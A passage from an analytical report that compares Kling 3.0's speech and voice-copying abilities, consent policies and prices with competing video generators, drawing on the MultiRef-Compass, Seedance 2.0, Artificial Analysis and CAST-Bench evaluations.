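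In scenes with several people, the software also treats the face that best matches the sound as the speaker's, so a line spoken by the wrong character wouldn't lower the score.

### How closely Kling copied the voices

Only Kling 3.0 and Seedance 2.0 took part in the test with recorded voices. Software turned the speech in the reference and the speech in the generated clip into two lists of numbers, a and b, that describe the speaker's voice. It then calculated their cosine similarity:

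s = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The result is 1 if the lists point in exactly the same direction and close to 0 if they have little in common. To find out what a good copy would score, the researchers generated pairs of clips with the same voice but different words. Most pairs had similarities between 0.30 and 0.45, so the researchers gave full marks to anything above 0.30. The other thresholds are 0.075, 0.15 and 0.225.

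Kling scored 1.72 out of 5 and Seedance 2.69. Kling's average means that at most 18% of its clips received full marks and over 60% had a similarity below 0.15. The researchers conclude that neither model reliably preserves the timbre of a supplied voice.

On the same samples, Kling scored a perfect 5.00 for speaker source and 4.56 for spoken content, ahead of Seedance on both. If Alan's line turned out like a typical clip from this test, he would say the right words, but a viewer who knew him might not recognise the voice.

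The evidence has some weaknesses. The test used only 50 samples, and the software excluded clips with less than two seconds of speech. The paper doesn't give the number that remained, but both averages are consistent with whole-number scores on 29 clips (totals of 50 points for Kling and 78 for Seedance). Music, sound effects and short lines can also lower the measured similarity of a good copy, and the pairs used to set the standard were synthetic speech.

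The paper also doesn't explain how the researchers gave Kling the voices. Omni can't generate sound with an ordinary video input, so they presumably turned the reference videos into elements. An element can take its voice from the video or from a separate recording, and a mistake at that step would lower the score. The result is still the best available evidence, but a user who needs a recognisable voice should check a short clip before generating a whole series.

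### Consent and copied voices

A 3-second video is enough to create a character with someone's face and voice, and many people have posted far more than that online. A user can build a Kling element from a clip of someone on social media without that person knowing.

Voice copying is already a problem for professional performers. According to Sina's *快手可灵Kling 3.0 AI视频工具* (2026), AI copies of voice actor Shen Anyu's voice had more than 100 million plays, and Shen's income fell by 80%. However, the article is unreliable about Kling. It praises Kling 3.0 for avoiding the problem by offering only 33 licensed voices, but Kling's guide explains how to upload a recording.

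Kling scores low on matching timbre, which gives people some protection against voice imitation. But 302.AI's test with a picture of Tony Leung Ka-fai suggests that a familiar face can make an inexact voice convincing.

Under Kling AI's *Terms of Service* (2026), users must own the material they upload or have the owner's permission. They also promise that using it won't violate anyone's personality rights, which in some countries cover the voice. The terms forbid impersonation and require users to label the results as Kling's work unless they have written permission not to.

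These rules put the responsibility on the user. If Alan sues over a copied voice, the user has to cover Kling's legal costs. Alan can't enforce the terms, because they give no rights to people who aren't party to the agreement. He would have to rely on the law or ask Kling to remove the clip.

Kling AI's *Community Guidelines* (2026) tell users to respect other people's reputation, likeness and privacy, but don't mention voices. The company checks content with software and human moderators, accepts reports from users, and can block a generation or close an account. It also bans removing AI labels without authorisation. A label shows that a clip is synthetic, but not whether the person whose voice it uses agreed to it.

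Kling doesn't seem to require proof of consent before it copies a voice. Its API request has fields for a name and a recording, but none for the speaker's permission. An automatic check can reject the request, though the API reference doesn't explain what would cause a rejection. *MultiRef-Compass* reports that safety filters reduced the number of samples to 282 for Seedance and 245 for Gemini-Omni, but reports no such losses for Kling. This suggests that Kling's filters are more permissive, but not that they let harmful material through, since the real people in the references came mainly from royalty-free footage.

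OpenAI has a stricter procedure for copying a voice from a recording, and only approved customers can use it. The speaker has to read a fixed sentence that gives OpenAI permission to create a synthetic version of the voice. OpenAI rejects the request if the voice in that recording doesn't match the voice in the sample. A clip from social media would not be enough, though someone could still try to fake the consent recording with another voice-copying tool.

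Even with Alan's permission, a user should be clear about what Alan is agreeing to. Kling's terms let the company train its models on uploaded material, and the user has to email Kling to opt out. Alan may be happy to appear in a sketch about a greedy dog but not want his voice in the training data.

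## What competing models offer: languages, voices and price

Several other companies sell models that generate speech together with video. Google has Veo 3.1 and the newer Gemini Omni. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, has Seedance 2.0 and 2.5. Alibaba has Wan 3.0 and HappyHorse 1.1, and the Chinese AI company MiniMax has H3.

Suppose a travel agency wants a 15-second advertisement set in Madrid, in which one of its guides speaks Spanish on screen in her real voice while a scooter passes from left to right. The agency needs a model that can generate Spanish speech, copy a recorded voice, generate stereo sound and produce a single 15-second clip. The table compares the models on those four points.

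| Model | Languages and varieties the maker names | Accepts a voice recording | Mono or stereo | Longest single clip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kling 3.0 | Chinese, English, Japanese, Korean and Spanish; five Chinese dialects and three English accents | Yes | Not stated | 15 s |
| Seedance 2.0 | Sichuan, Northeastern and Cantonese dialects; full language list not checked | Yes, up to 3 audio clips | Stereo | 15 s |
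| Gemini Omni Flash | English; Google has not evaluated others (version 1.1) | Not through the API (version 1.1) | Not stated (version 1.1) | 10 s in version 1.1, 15 s in 1.2 |
| Veo 3.1 | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | 8 s |
| Seedance 2.5, Wan 3.0, HappyHorse 1.1, MiniMax H3 | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |

"Not stated" means that the maker's guide leaves the point out. "Not checked" means that this comparison does not cover the point, so the model may still have the feature. The gaps in the last row matter because those models include some of Kling's strongest competitors. Seedance 2.5 came out in July 2026 and quickly became the first choice of many creators, according to 杨, in *快手可灵发布Kling 4.0*, a report for the financial news site Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻). Alibaba and MiniMax attract users with good value for money.

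### An unlisted language may still work

Kling 3.0 is the only model in the table with Spanish on its list, but that doesn't rule out the others. Google promises full support only for English in its developer guide to Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash. It hasn't evaluated other languages and tells developers that "they may work but results can vary". The Spanish advertisement might turn out well, but the agency would have to pay for a clip to find out.

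Although Chinese support isn't promised, most of Gemini-Omni's Chinese speech met the accuracy standard in *MultiRef-Compass*. Too much of it failed, however, for an agency to use it without checking.

If the agency also wanted a version in French, which Kling 3.0 doesn't list, Kling would probably translate the lines into English, while Omni might produce French speech. Omni could therefore be the better choice, even though it lists fewer languages.

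Seedance 2.0 is easiest to compare with Kling on dialects. ByteDance Seed's technical report *Seedance 2.0* (2026) lists Sichuan, Northeastern and Cantonese speech, along with traditional opera and singing. Kling's list has the same three dialects plus Beijing and Taiwanese. Both companies give examples rather than a complete list, so Seedance may also support the other two. Neither list shows how often a character keeps to the requested dialect for a whole line, so the lists don't establish which model is better at dialects.

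ByteDance also reports that Seedance 2.0 follows instructions for dialects, opera and singing much more accurately than the previous version did. A yes-or-no feature table would not show that improvement, or distinguish a model that gets Cantonese tones right from one that only has a vaguely southern Chinese accent.

### Supplying a voice

With a Kling element, the agency could reuse its guide's face and voice in next month's advertisement. Seedance 2.0 takes up to nine images, three videos and three audio clips as references for each generation. The agency could use one audio clip for the guide's voice and another for music.

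Developers who use Omni 1.1 can give the model a reference for the guide's appearance but not for her voice, because Google's API doesn't accept audio references and the model ignores the sound in a reference video. The model can't edit voices either, so the agency can't change the guide's voice in a clip and keep the rest.

Google's consumer products have offered more than its API. At Omni's launch, Google said voices would be the first kind of audio reference it supported, and it announced avatars that use a person's own voice and likeness, according to Windows Report's *Google's New 'Gemini Omni Flash' Model Can Generate "Anything From Any Input"*. Google Cloud later promised business customers audio references "soon".

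It's unclear whether version 1.2 has delivered them. 杨's (2026) report for the technology site DoNews, *谷歌 Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash 发布，原生 15 秒生成、较 1.1 降价 30%*, lists "audio cues" among the things that can guide the new version. This could mean an uploaded recording or just a written description of the sound. The report also mentions control over several speakers, clearer lip sync and more natural dialogue.

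Omni also lets developers carry a voice from one shot to the next by extending a clip, up to 10 seconds at a time, to a total of 40 seconds in version 1.1. The model uses the last 10 seconds of the existing clip as context, which should help the guide sound the same in the new part. This works for dialogue only if Omni generated the earlier clip, so developers can't upload footage of the guide talking and have her say something new.

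The extension method could suit one continuous scene. It is less useful for a series, since the agency can't reuse the voice from a finished advertisement in a new one. Kling's saved elements are designed for this. But neither Kling 3.0 nor Seedance 2.0 copied voices reliably in *MultiRef-Compass*, so the "yes" in both rows means only that the agency can upload the recording.

### Stereo and clip length

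Seedance 2.0 generates stereo sound, which would suit a moving source such as the passing scooter. ByteDance calls this feature both "dual-channel" and "binaural". Strictly speaking, binaural audio imitates how sound reaches each ear, and can make a voice seem to come from behind someone wearing headphones. Because ByteDance uses the two terms interchangeably, the feature may be no more than ordinary stereo.

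Kling AI's guide to Video 3.0 doesn't mention the number of audio channels. The company presents stereo as new in Kling 4.0, which suggests that 3.0 is mono. A user can check by comparing a clip's left and right channels in an audio editor. A two-channel file can still be mono, because both channels may contain the same recording.

Clip length is easier to compare. The villa terrace conversation fits in one clip from Kling 3.0, Seedance 2.0 or Omni 1.2, but it is too long for Veo 3.1, whose eight-second clips hold about 20 words at an ordinary speaking pace.

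Google advertised "natural conversations" when it released Veo 3.1, in *Introducing Veo 3.1 and new creative capabilities in the Gemini API* (Fortin, Cobo and Vernade, 2025). A conversation in a single clip could hardly go beyond a question and an answer. Users can extend a clip, according to Google's *Membuat video dengan Veo 3.1 di Gemini API*, the Indonesian edition of the developer guide, but they have to divide the script between the two parts.

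When Kling 3.0 came out in February 2026, its 15-second clip limit was almost twice that of Google's Veo. Seedance 2.0, released in China that month, also had a 15-second limit. Google matched this limit on 5 November with Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash, which Nangia (2026) introduced as a cheaper model with 15-second clips.

### Sora 2

OpenAI's Sora 2 is no longer a competitor. 杨 reports for Wallstreetcn that OpenAI had shut down the Sora project by late September 2026, but gives no separate closing dates for the app and the API. Some Sora users moved to Chinese services, which helped Kling for a time, before ByteDance took the lead with Seedance. Sora 2 still appears in tests from earlier in the year, mainly useful as a point of reference.

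### What 15 seconds of Kling 3.0 costs

Kling charges by the second, in credits. At 1080p, Video 3.0 costs 12 credits a second with native audio and 8 without, according to Kling AI's February guide. Voice control adds 2 credits a second to the price with audio. A 15-second clip therefore costs:

- 15 × 8 = 120 credits without sound
- 15 × 12 = 180 credits with native audio
- 15 × 14 = 210 credits with native audio and voice control

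The price in dollars depends on the subscription. In late November 2026, Kling AI listed its Standard plan, which includes 660 credits a month, at $6.99 for the first month and $8.80 for the next. At the renewal price, 100 credits cost about $1.33, so the three versions of the clip cost $1.60, $2.40 and $2.80. A month's credits cover exactly three 15-second clips with sound and one without.

Kling also advertises the Standard plan as enough for 33 videos at 720p, or 20 credits per video. Those can't be Video 3.0 clips with sound, which cost 9 credits a second at 720p. Even the shortest clip, at three seconds, costs 27 credits, so the plan would cover 24.

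Voice control adds 40 cents to each of the travel agency's 15-second clips. A three-second test of the copied voice would cost 42 credits, or 56 cents, and fit about seven words.

### How that compares with Google's prices

Google charges developers for what they generate, without a monthly plan. Google Cloud priced the earlier Omni Flash at $0.10 a second, and Nangia announced a 30% cut for version 1.2. The resulting price of $0.07 a second matches the 720p price in DoNews. For 1080p, TrustList's *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (2026), a software directory listing based on Google's pricing page, gives $0.104 a second.

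Veo 3.1 is much more expensive. In *The documentation for Veo 3.1 using table is incostient*, a post on Google's developer forum, a developer quotes $0.40 a second from the API documentation but $0.40 for a whole video from another Google page, and asks which is right. The price per second is more plausible, because Pika, which resells the model, also charges $0.40 a second with sound. Pika charges $0.20 without sound, so sound doubles the price of Veo there, while it adds 50% to the price of Kling 3.0.

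The next table shows prices for 1080p video with sound but without Kling's voice control. The Ultra plan provides 26,000 credits a month for $159.99 on renewal.

| Model | Price per second | Price for 15 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Kling 3.0 on the Ultra plan | $0.074 | $1.11 |
| Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash | $0.104 | $1.56 |
| Kling 3.0 on the Standard plan | $0.16 | $2.40 |
| Veo 3.1 | $0.40 | $6.00, in more than one clip |

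Whether Kling or Omni is cheaper depends on how much video the agency makes. Kling's two middle plans, Pro and Premier, also cost more per second than Omni, so only Ultra can be cheaper. For Ultra to save money, the agency would need at least 103 clips a month, each 15 seconds long, because 102 such clips from Omni would cost $159.12, slightly less than the subscription. Someone who makes a few advertisements a year would pay less with Omni.

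The comparison at 1080p isn't exact, because Google produces Omni's video by enlarging a lower-resolution version and the two pictures may not be equally sharp. At 720p, 15 seconds of video costs $1.80 on Kling's Standard plan and about $1.05 with Omni. Kling also sells API access at separate prices, which may suit a developer better than a subscription.

Failed attempts can matter more than any of these differences. Suppose Kling needs two attempts to get the advertisement right and Omni needs four. On the Standard plan, Kling would then cost $4.80 and Omni $6.24, although Omni is cheaper per second.

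Omni users can reduce the cost of failed attempts by making a draft at 360p, correcting it through follow-up instructions and raising the resolution at the end. TrustList lists 360p at $0.023 a second, so a 15-second draft costs about 35 cents. Small mouth movements are hard to judge at that resolution, but the agency could still hear whether the Spanish is right. In Kling 3.0, the cheapest way to test the same dialogue is at 720p, which costs only a quarter less than 1080p.

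## ByteDance's comparison of six models' sound

ByteDance published ratings of six models' sound in its April 2026 paper *Seedance 2.0*. Its raters found the timing of sound and picture acceptable in 67% of the clips from Kling 3.0, and how well the sound followed the prompt acceptable in 54%. At 54%, a user who cared only about whether the sound followed the prompt would need 1 / 0.54 ≈ 1.9 attempts on average to get a usable clip.

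ByteDance's own Seedance 2.0 did much better, at 93% and 84%. But ByteDance designed the test and had a new model to sell.

### How the test worked

ByteDance compared Kling 2.6 and 3.0 with Google's Veo 3.1, OpenAI's Sora 2 Pro, and its own Seedance 1.5 and 2.0. In the main round, the models worked from written prompts alone. A second round added a starting image and replaced Sora 2 Pro with Alibaba's Wan 2.6.

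People from the media industry helped design the test, and ByteDance recruited evaluators from advertising and game production. The evaluators judged subjective qualities without knowing which model had made each clip, while software measured more objective ones, such as the stability of movement. ByteDance doesn't specify whether people or software scored the audio, but the averages are consistent with whole-number ratings by people. It also doesn't say how many people rated each clip.

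Scores run from 1 to 5. In *Seedance 1.5 pro* (2025), which describes the previous version of the test, 1 means "extremely dissatisfied" and 5 means "extremely satisfied". ByteDance counts a clip as usable if it scores at least 3. The earlier report also defines the audio scores:

- Audio quality is about the sound itself. Distortion, cut-off words and unnatural voices cost points.
- Audio-visual sync is about timing. Lips should match speech, and a slammed door should be audible when it shuts.
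- Audio prompt following is about whether the clip has the words, effects, language and dialect that the user requested. Speech without lip movement also counts as a fault here.

If the Cantonese office manager spoke clear Mandarin with perfect lip sync, the clip should score well on the first two measures and badly on the third.

ByteDance doesn't state the number of prompts, but it can be worked out from the percentages. For Kling 3.0, 66.52% and 54.02% are 149 and 121 clips out of 224. The averages for the 17 sound categories also imply how many clips are in each, and these counts add up to 224. The same method gives 214 clips for Sora 2 Pro and 195 for Veo 3.1, so some of their clips are missing, perhaps because filters blocked the prompts.

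### Sync for different kinds of speech

The table shows the sync scores for speech and singing in the main round. The clip counts are inferred from the averages and apply to the Kling and Seedance models.

| Category | Clips | Kling 2.6 | Kling 3.0 | Seedance 1.5 | Seedance 2.0 | Sora 2 Pro | Veo 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 12 | 2.83 | 3.00 | 3.50 | 4.17 | 3.00 | 2.40 |
| Chinese multi-person dialogue | 14 | 2.36 | 2.93 | 2.36 | 3.86 | 2.64 | 2.10 |
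| Chinese dialect or accent | 22 | 2.68 | 3.14 | 3.00 | 3.64 | 2.67 | 2.50 |
| Other languages | 34 | 2.88 | 2.97 | 2.74 | 3.88 | 2.53 | 2.68 |
| Chinese opera | 8 | 2.38 | 2.63 | 2.63 | 3.63 | 2.50 | 2.71 |
| Singing or rap | 7 | 3.00 | 2.57 | 3.29 | 4.14 | 3.50 | 3.00 |

ByteDance calls the fourth category "minority languages". This evidently means languages other than Chinese and English, since the second round replaces the category with Japanese, Korean, Indonesian, Portuguese and Spanish.

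Kling 3.0 came second to Seedance 2.0 in multi-person dialogue, dialects and other languages. It came last in singing and rap. In opera, it tied with Seedance 1.5 and scored slightly below Veo 3.1, but one more point on one clip would have put it ahead of Veo.

The dialogue result matters most for a scene like the family in the living room. It supports Kling's claim of progress with several speakers, and the second round had a similar gain for Chinese conversation, from 2.08 to 2.73. Neither result separates scenes with two speakers from those with three or more, and both averages for Kling 3.0 are still below the 3 that ByteDance considers usable. ByteDance says Seedance 2.0 also still makes lip-sync errors in scenes with several speakers.

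### Whether the speech is what the user asked for

Good sync can hide the wrong language or dialect. The next table has the prompt-following scores for the same round.

| Category | Kling 2.6 | Kling 3.0 | Seedance 1.5 | Seedance 2.0 | Sora 2 Pro | Veo 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2.25 | 3.33 | 3.25 | 4.25 | 3.64 | 3.00 |
| Chinese multi-person dialogue | 2.00 | 2.79 | 2.36 | 3.29 | 2.21 | 1.80 |
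| Chinese dialect or accent | 1.23 | 1.86 | 1.82 | 2.91 | 1.86 | 1.20 |
| Other languages | 1.03 | 2.18 | 3.26 | 3.74 | 3.12 | 2.61 |
| Chinese opera | 1.63 | 2.13 | 1.75 | 3.50 | 2.33 | 1.29 |
| Singing or rap | 3.14 | 3.43 | 2.14 | 3.71 | 3.67 | 2.17 |

For dialects, Kling 3.0 scored 3.14 on sync but 1.86 on following the prompt. The most likely explanation is that characters often spoke in time with their lips but in the wrong dialect or in plain Mandarin, although a missing word or sound effect would also lower the prompt score. The low score is a reason to be cautious about Kling's list of five Chinese dialects. ByteDance mentions Sichuan, Northeastern and Cantonese speech but doesn't score each dialect separately, so Kling may handle some of them better than others.

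Kling 3.0 did much better on dialects in the second round, scoring 3.08 for prompt following. The two rounds used different material, and the second had only about 12 dialect clips, so it's hard to tell which score is more typical.

Kling 2.6's score of 1.03 in other languages is almost the lowest possible. If the ratings were whole numbers, 33 of the 34 clips got a 1 and the other got a 2. Such a low score is expected from a model that translates everything except Chinese and English into English.

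In the second round, ByteDance also scored each language separately:

| Language | Kling 2.6, prompt following | Kling 3.0, prompt following | Kling 3.0, sync | Seedance 2.0, prompt following |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2.40 | 2.80 | 3.00 | 4.20 |
| Japanese | 1.00 | 2.50 | 2.88 | 3.13 |
| Korean | 1.00 | 3.25 | 2.88 | 3.38 |
| Spanish | 1.57 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| Portuguese | 1.38 | 3.00 | 2.88 | 3.63 |
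| Indonesian | 1.29 | 1.71 | 3.57 | 4.14 |

Japanese, Korean and Spanish, the three languages that Kling added in 3.0, all improved a lot. The scores don't measure mispronounced words, so they don't show whether the boy at the Japanese station would read his characters correctly. Each language had only seven or eight clips, except English, which had 15.

Indonesian is not on Kling's list of supported languages, and Kling 3.0 seems to have fallen back to English. Its sync score was highest in Indonesian, but its score for following the prompt was lowest, as would happen if the characters spoke well-synchronised English.

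Portuguese is not on the list for 3.0 either, but it scored as high as Spanish. Kling 3.0 may speak some Portuguese despite the stated rule, or the raters may have been lenient about a Spanish-sounding accent. A user with a Portuguese script could try one short line before assuming the model will translate the script.

### Progress from Kling 2.6 to 3.0

Between the two versions, Kling's average scores in the main round rose from 2.46 to 2.74 for audio quality, from 2.67 to 2.78 for sync, and from 2.00 to 2.54 for prompt following. About a third of the gain in prompt following came from the 34 clips in other languages.

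The 0.11-point gain in sync from Kling 2.6 to 3.0 is small and could easily be chance, since scores vary by a little under one point from clip to clip and each version had 224 clips. The share of usable clips rose from 58% to 67%, but the share scoring 4 or 5 fell from 19% to 15%.

Sync improved in 11 of the 17 categories and got worse in the other six. The gains are mostly in speech. The combined average rose from 2.67 to 2.96 across the three categories of ordinary Chinese speech (dialect, multi-person dialogue and variety-show presenting), opera, English and other languages. In the other 11 categories, which include singing, animals and musical instruments, it fell from 2.67 to 2.65.

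The singing score fell from 3.00 to 2.57, which ByteDance describes as a regression, but the drop amounts to only three points across seven clips. In the second round, the singing score rose from 2.33 to 3.10. Of the six categories that got worse in the main round, only musical instruments also got worse in the second, from 2.86 to 2.67. The evidence that the new version is worse is therefore slightly stronger for musical instruments than for singing.

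Another of the six categories is speech combined with action, such as a person talking while handling an object. The sync score for this category fell from 2.64 to 2.36, although it rose from 2.00 to 2.25 in the most similar category of the second round. Kling 3.0 scored below 3 in both, so a scene like Grace protecting her cookie while she shouts at Alan may need several attempts.

### How ByteDance's interests could affect the results

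The most serious problem is that ByteDance uses the test to develop its models, an opportunity Kling's developers did not have. According to *Seedance 1.5 pro*, the results guide development and help the team improve the models quickly. Seedance 2.0 may therefore be especially good at the kinds of prompt in the test, even if nobody intended this.

The choice of prompts could also help Seedance. About 51 of the 224 clips are in Chinese categories, including opera, which ByteDance promotes as a use for Seedance, and only 12 are in the English category. This mix disadvantages Google's and OpenAI's models more than Kling, whose developers are also Chinese. It doesn't explain Seedance 2.0's lead, because Seedance's advantage over Kling 3.0 in sync is larger in English (1.17 points) than in any of the four Chinese categories.

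ByteDance doesn't give its settings for Kling or say whether it adapted the prompts to each model. Kling 3.0 might have done better with prompts that labelled the speakers and put delivery notes in brackets.

The figures also contain at least one error. One table gives Kling 2.6 a score of 0.56 for following prompts about animal sounds, which is impossible on a scale that starts at 1. ByteDance treats the score as real, describing it as "nearly zero prompt following". The model's overall average is correct only if the true score is around 2.5, so 0.56 is probably a misprint for 2.56.

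The comparison between the two Kling versions is less likely to be biased. ByteDance gains nothing by exaggerating Kling's progress and, if anything, would prefer its current rival to look weak. Both versions were given the same prompts, so a badly chosen set would affect both, though not necessarily to the same degree. The ranking of Kling 3.0 against Sora and Veo is also fairly safe from commercial bias, though the large share of Chinese prompts and the missing clips could still skew it.

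*MultiRef-Compass*, whose authors are from the Kling Team, also put Seedance 2.0 ahead on lip sync and voice copying, though the gap in lip sync was much smaller.

ByteDance also tested references by giving the models a picture and a recording together. Seedance 2.0 scored 2.29 out of 3 for carrying out the task, and Kling's Omni model scored 2.11. For resemblance to the references, they scored 2.37 and 2.05 out of 5. These scores combine face and voice, but ByteDance agrees that the task is difficult for both models. Both companies report this weakness in their own models, so it is probably real.

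### What blind voters prefer

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, ranks video generators by showing people two clips made from the same prompt and asking which they prefer. The voters don't know which models made them. The company turns the votes into Elo scores, a system best known from chess. On the usual Elo scale, a model that is D points ahead should win this share of the votes:

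P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A model with a 100-point lead therefore wins about 64% of the time. The table compares ByteDance's averages with the Elo scores from Artificial Analysis' *Text to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)* from around June 2026.

| Model | Audio quality | Sync | Prompt following | Elo from blind votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.0 | 3.63 | 3.75 | 3.56 | 1,211 |
| Veo 3.1 | 2.62 | 2.54 | 2.24 | 1,094 |
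| Kling 3.0 | 2.74 | 2.78 | 2.54 | 1,093 |
| Sora 2 Pro | 2.76 | 2.65 | 2.92 | 1,072 |
| Seedance 1.5 | 2.88 | 2.91 | 2.69 | 1,000 |
| Kling 2.6 | 2.46 | 2.67 | 2.00 | 982 |

Kling's Elo scores are for the 1080p "Pro" versions. Video 3.0 Omni was third of 23 models at the time, with 1,099, and Video 3.0 was fifth. The models ranked third to fifth were effectively tied, because each score has a margin of about 9 points either way.

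Voters agreed with ByteDance that Seedance 2.0 was the best of the six and that Kling 3.0 was a clear improvement on 2.6. The scores predict that viewers would choose 3.0 over 2.6 about 65% of the time and Seedance 2.0 over Kling 3.0 about 66% of the time.

Voters and ByteDance's raters disagreed about Seedance 1.5, which the raters placed second for audio quality and sync. The raters weren't necessarily biased, because voters choose between whole videos, and the same raters gave Seedance 1.5 the lowest score of the six for movement. A clip with good sound could easily lose if its movement was stiff.

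Comparing the rankings with and without sound gives a better clue about the models' sound. In Artificial Analysis' silent ranking from the same period, Seedance 2.0 led Kling 3.0 by 23 points (1,273 to 1,250), which would give it 53% of the votes between them. With sound, it led by 118 points. The rankings use separate votes, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that much of Seedance's advantage over Kling comes from its sound.

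Kling 3.0 has fallen in the rankings since then as newer models arrived. For video generated from an image, Video 3.0 ranked 13th of 31 around August in Artificial Analysis' *Image to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)*. By about October it ranked 18th of 23 in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Video-I2V v1.1*, one place below Omni. MiniMax H3 was first and Seedance 2.0 was seventh. Seedance 2.0's lead over Kling 3.0 had hardly changed, from 119 points in August to 121 in October.

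The voters also changed, from users of the site in the August ranking to only screened evaluators in the October one. Artificial Analysis' current *Video Generation Benchmarking Methodology* requires evaluators to watch at least eight seconds of each clip and asks them to judge the sound on headphones. The company also evens out the volume so that louder clips have no advantage.

Evaluators still give one overall preference, with no separate score for sound. Dialogue and lip sync is one of ten capabilities the prompts test, and most votes concern the others, such as physics, lighting and on-screen text. A model could therefore rank well even if it regularly gave lines to the wrong character. Artificial Analysis also ranks models on individual capabilities once there are enough votes, and a dialogue ranking would be a closer check on ByteDance's scores.

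## CAST-Bench: an academic test of twelve models

ByteDance and the Kling Team both included their own models in the tests they ran. *CAST-Bench*, from November 2026, has six authors who list only Chinese universities as their affiliations, and its results are less favorable to Kling. On single-shot scenes, Seedance 2.5 came first of twelve models with 78.1 out of 100, while Video 3.0 Omni came ninth with 69.8 and Video 3.0 tenth with 68.7. On scenes with cuts, Omni came fifth of nine with 60.2 and Video 3.0 seventh with 57.9.

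These totals also cover things like anatomy and on-screen text, so the separate speech scores are more useful to anyone writing dialogue.

### How the test works

The researchers wrote 100 prompts for each of nine kinds of sound: speech, vocal sounds such as coughs and laughter, animals, objects, actions, ambience, musical instruments, background music and sound effects. Of the 900 prompts, 439 call for a single shot and 461 for two to nine shots.

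Each prompt began as a structured list of who or what is in the scene and which sounds they make. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 turned the list into ordinary text. The video models received only the text, while the judges could also consult the list. For the family in the living room, the list would assign "It's the best twist ever!" to the boy, so a clip in which his father says it would lose points.

The researchers ran every prompt three times on each model. Clips lasted about ten seconds, or eight for Veo 3.1. Three of the models can't generate several shots, so the researchers ran only the single-shot test on them.

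The researchers convert 18 metrics to a scale from 0 to 100 and combine them. Five count for 10% each: face consistency, audio quality, the presence of the requested sounds, and two speech metrics called speaker match and line correctness. The other 13 share the remaining 50% equally.

### What the speech metrics measure

Line correctness is about the words. Qwen3-ASR, a speech recognition program from Alibaba, transcribes the clip, and the researchers calculate the word error rate:

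WER = (S + D + I) / N

Here S is the number of words replaced by others, D the number missing, I the number added and N the number requested. The score is 1 − WER, with a minimum of 0. Suppose the woman on the terrace says "The trees" instead of "These trees" and adds "darling" to the end of her ten-word question. One word is replaced and one is added, so the WER is 20% and the score is 0.80.

Each error lowers the score more when the line is short. If a character says "I love summer" perfectly and then adds three more words, the error rate is 100% and the score is 0.

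Speaker match is about who says what. Qwen3-Omni, a model that can process video and sound, first writes a transcript with a short description of each speaker. Qwen3-VL, a related model, compares this transcript with the prompt. It gives one score from 1 to 5 for whether the right people speak and another from 1 to 5 for whether they say the right lines. If a line is missing or comes from the wrong person, the second score can be no higher than 3. Qwen3-VL works from the transcript at this stage, so it can't correct the error if Qwen3-Omni confuses two voices.

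Both lip-sync metrics come from SyncNet, a program described in Chung and Zisserman's *Out of time*. It compares 0.2 seconds of mouth movement with the sound at many possible delays. Each comparison gives a distance, which is small if the lips and the sound fit. Lip offset is the delay with the smallest distance, measured in frames of 40 milliseconds. Lip match is the median distance minus the smallest one.

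For example, if the distances at five delays are 12, 13, 7, 13 and 14, the median is 13 and lip match is 6. If the smallest distance were 10 instead of 7, lip match would be only 3, because no delay would fit much better than the others. Chung and Zisserman's two examples of matching speech score around 6 to 7. In one, the sound runs ahead of the picture, but this doesn't lower the score because lip match doesn't depend on which delay fits best. *KeyFace* (2025) reports that the measure hardly changes until the shift reaches about 400 milliseconds.

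Lip match is also a poor guide to what viewers think. In *PVSync*, Stephen, Menon and colleagues (2026) had 180 people rate clips from 13 talking-head models, after correcting any delay. SyncNet's ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.34 with the human ranking, against 0.83 for their own program, where 1 means the same order and around 0 means unrelated orders. They had an interest in showing that SyncNet needed replacing, but *THEval. Evaluation Framework for Talking Head Video Generation* (2025) makes the same criticism and notes that some generated videos score well above real footage. A man whose lips never close for the *p* in "pop" could get a good score if his mouth otherwise moved in time.

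### The overall results

| Model | Single shot | Several shots |
|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.5 | 78.1 | 73.2 |
| Seedance 2.0 | 78.0 | 72.1 |
| MiniMax H3 | 77.9 | 69.4 |
| HappyHorse 1.1 | 77.4 | 66.4 |
| Veo 3.1 | 74.5 | 56.9 |
| LTX-2.3 | 73.6 | Not supported |
| LTX-2.5 | 73.6 | 56.1 |
| Wan 2.7 | 70.4 | 59.8 |
| Kling Video 3.0 Omni | 69.8 | 60.2 |
| Kling Video 3.0 | 68.7 | 57.9 |
| daVinci-MagiHuman | 67.7 | Not supported |
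| Ovi | 62.3 | Not supported |

The researchers recalculated the scores of Seedance 2.0, Wan 2.7 and Video 3.0 from smaller samples of the prompts. The order stayed the same, but scores moved by up to nearly three points. Omni is 0.6 points behind Wan 2.7 on single shots and 0.4 ahead on multiple shots, so those two are effectively tied.

The researchers published the weight of each metric, so readers can work out why Omni scored 8.3 points below Seedance 2.5 on single shots. About 3 points come from five speech metrics, the four above and one for emotion. On-screen text accounts for another 1.5 and inconsistent faces for 1.4. Most of the rest comes from distorted bodies, unnatural movement and characters who don't fit their descriptions. A good part of the gap is therefore irrelevant to someone who only needs a person to say a line in a scene without text.

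### How the Kling models did on speech

| Metric | Omni | Video 3.0 | Seedance 2.5 | MiniMax H3 | Veo 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Single shot** | | | | | |
| Line correctness (0 to 1) | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.70 |
| Speaker match (2 to 10) | 7.12 | 6.68 | 7.96 | 7.56 | 6.80 |
| Lip offset (frames, lower is better) | 1.8 | 2.8 | 2.6 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Lip match (higher is better) | 3.1 | 3.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 | 4.4 |
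| **Several shots** | | | | | |
| Line correctness | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.36 |
| Speaker match | 5.52 | 5.12 | 6.32 | 6.25 | 5.04 |
| Lip offset | 6.1 | 7.1 | 7.1 | 7.3 | 7.5 |
| Lip match | 2.9 | 2.6 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 2.9 |

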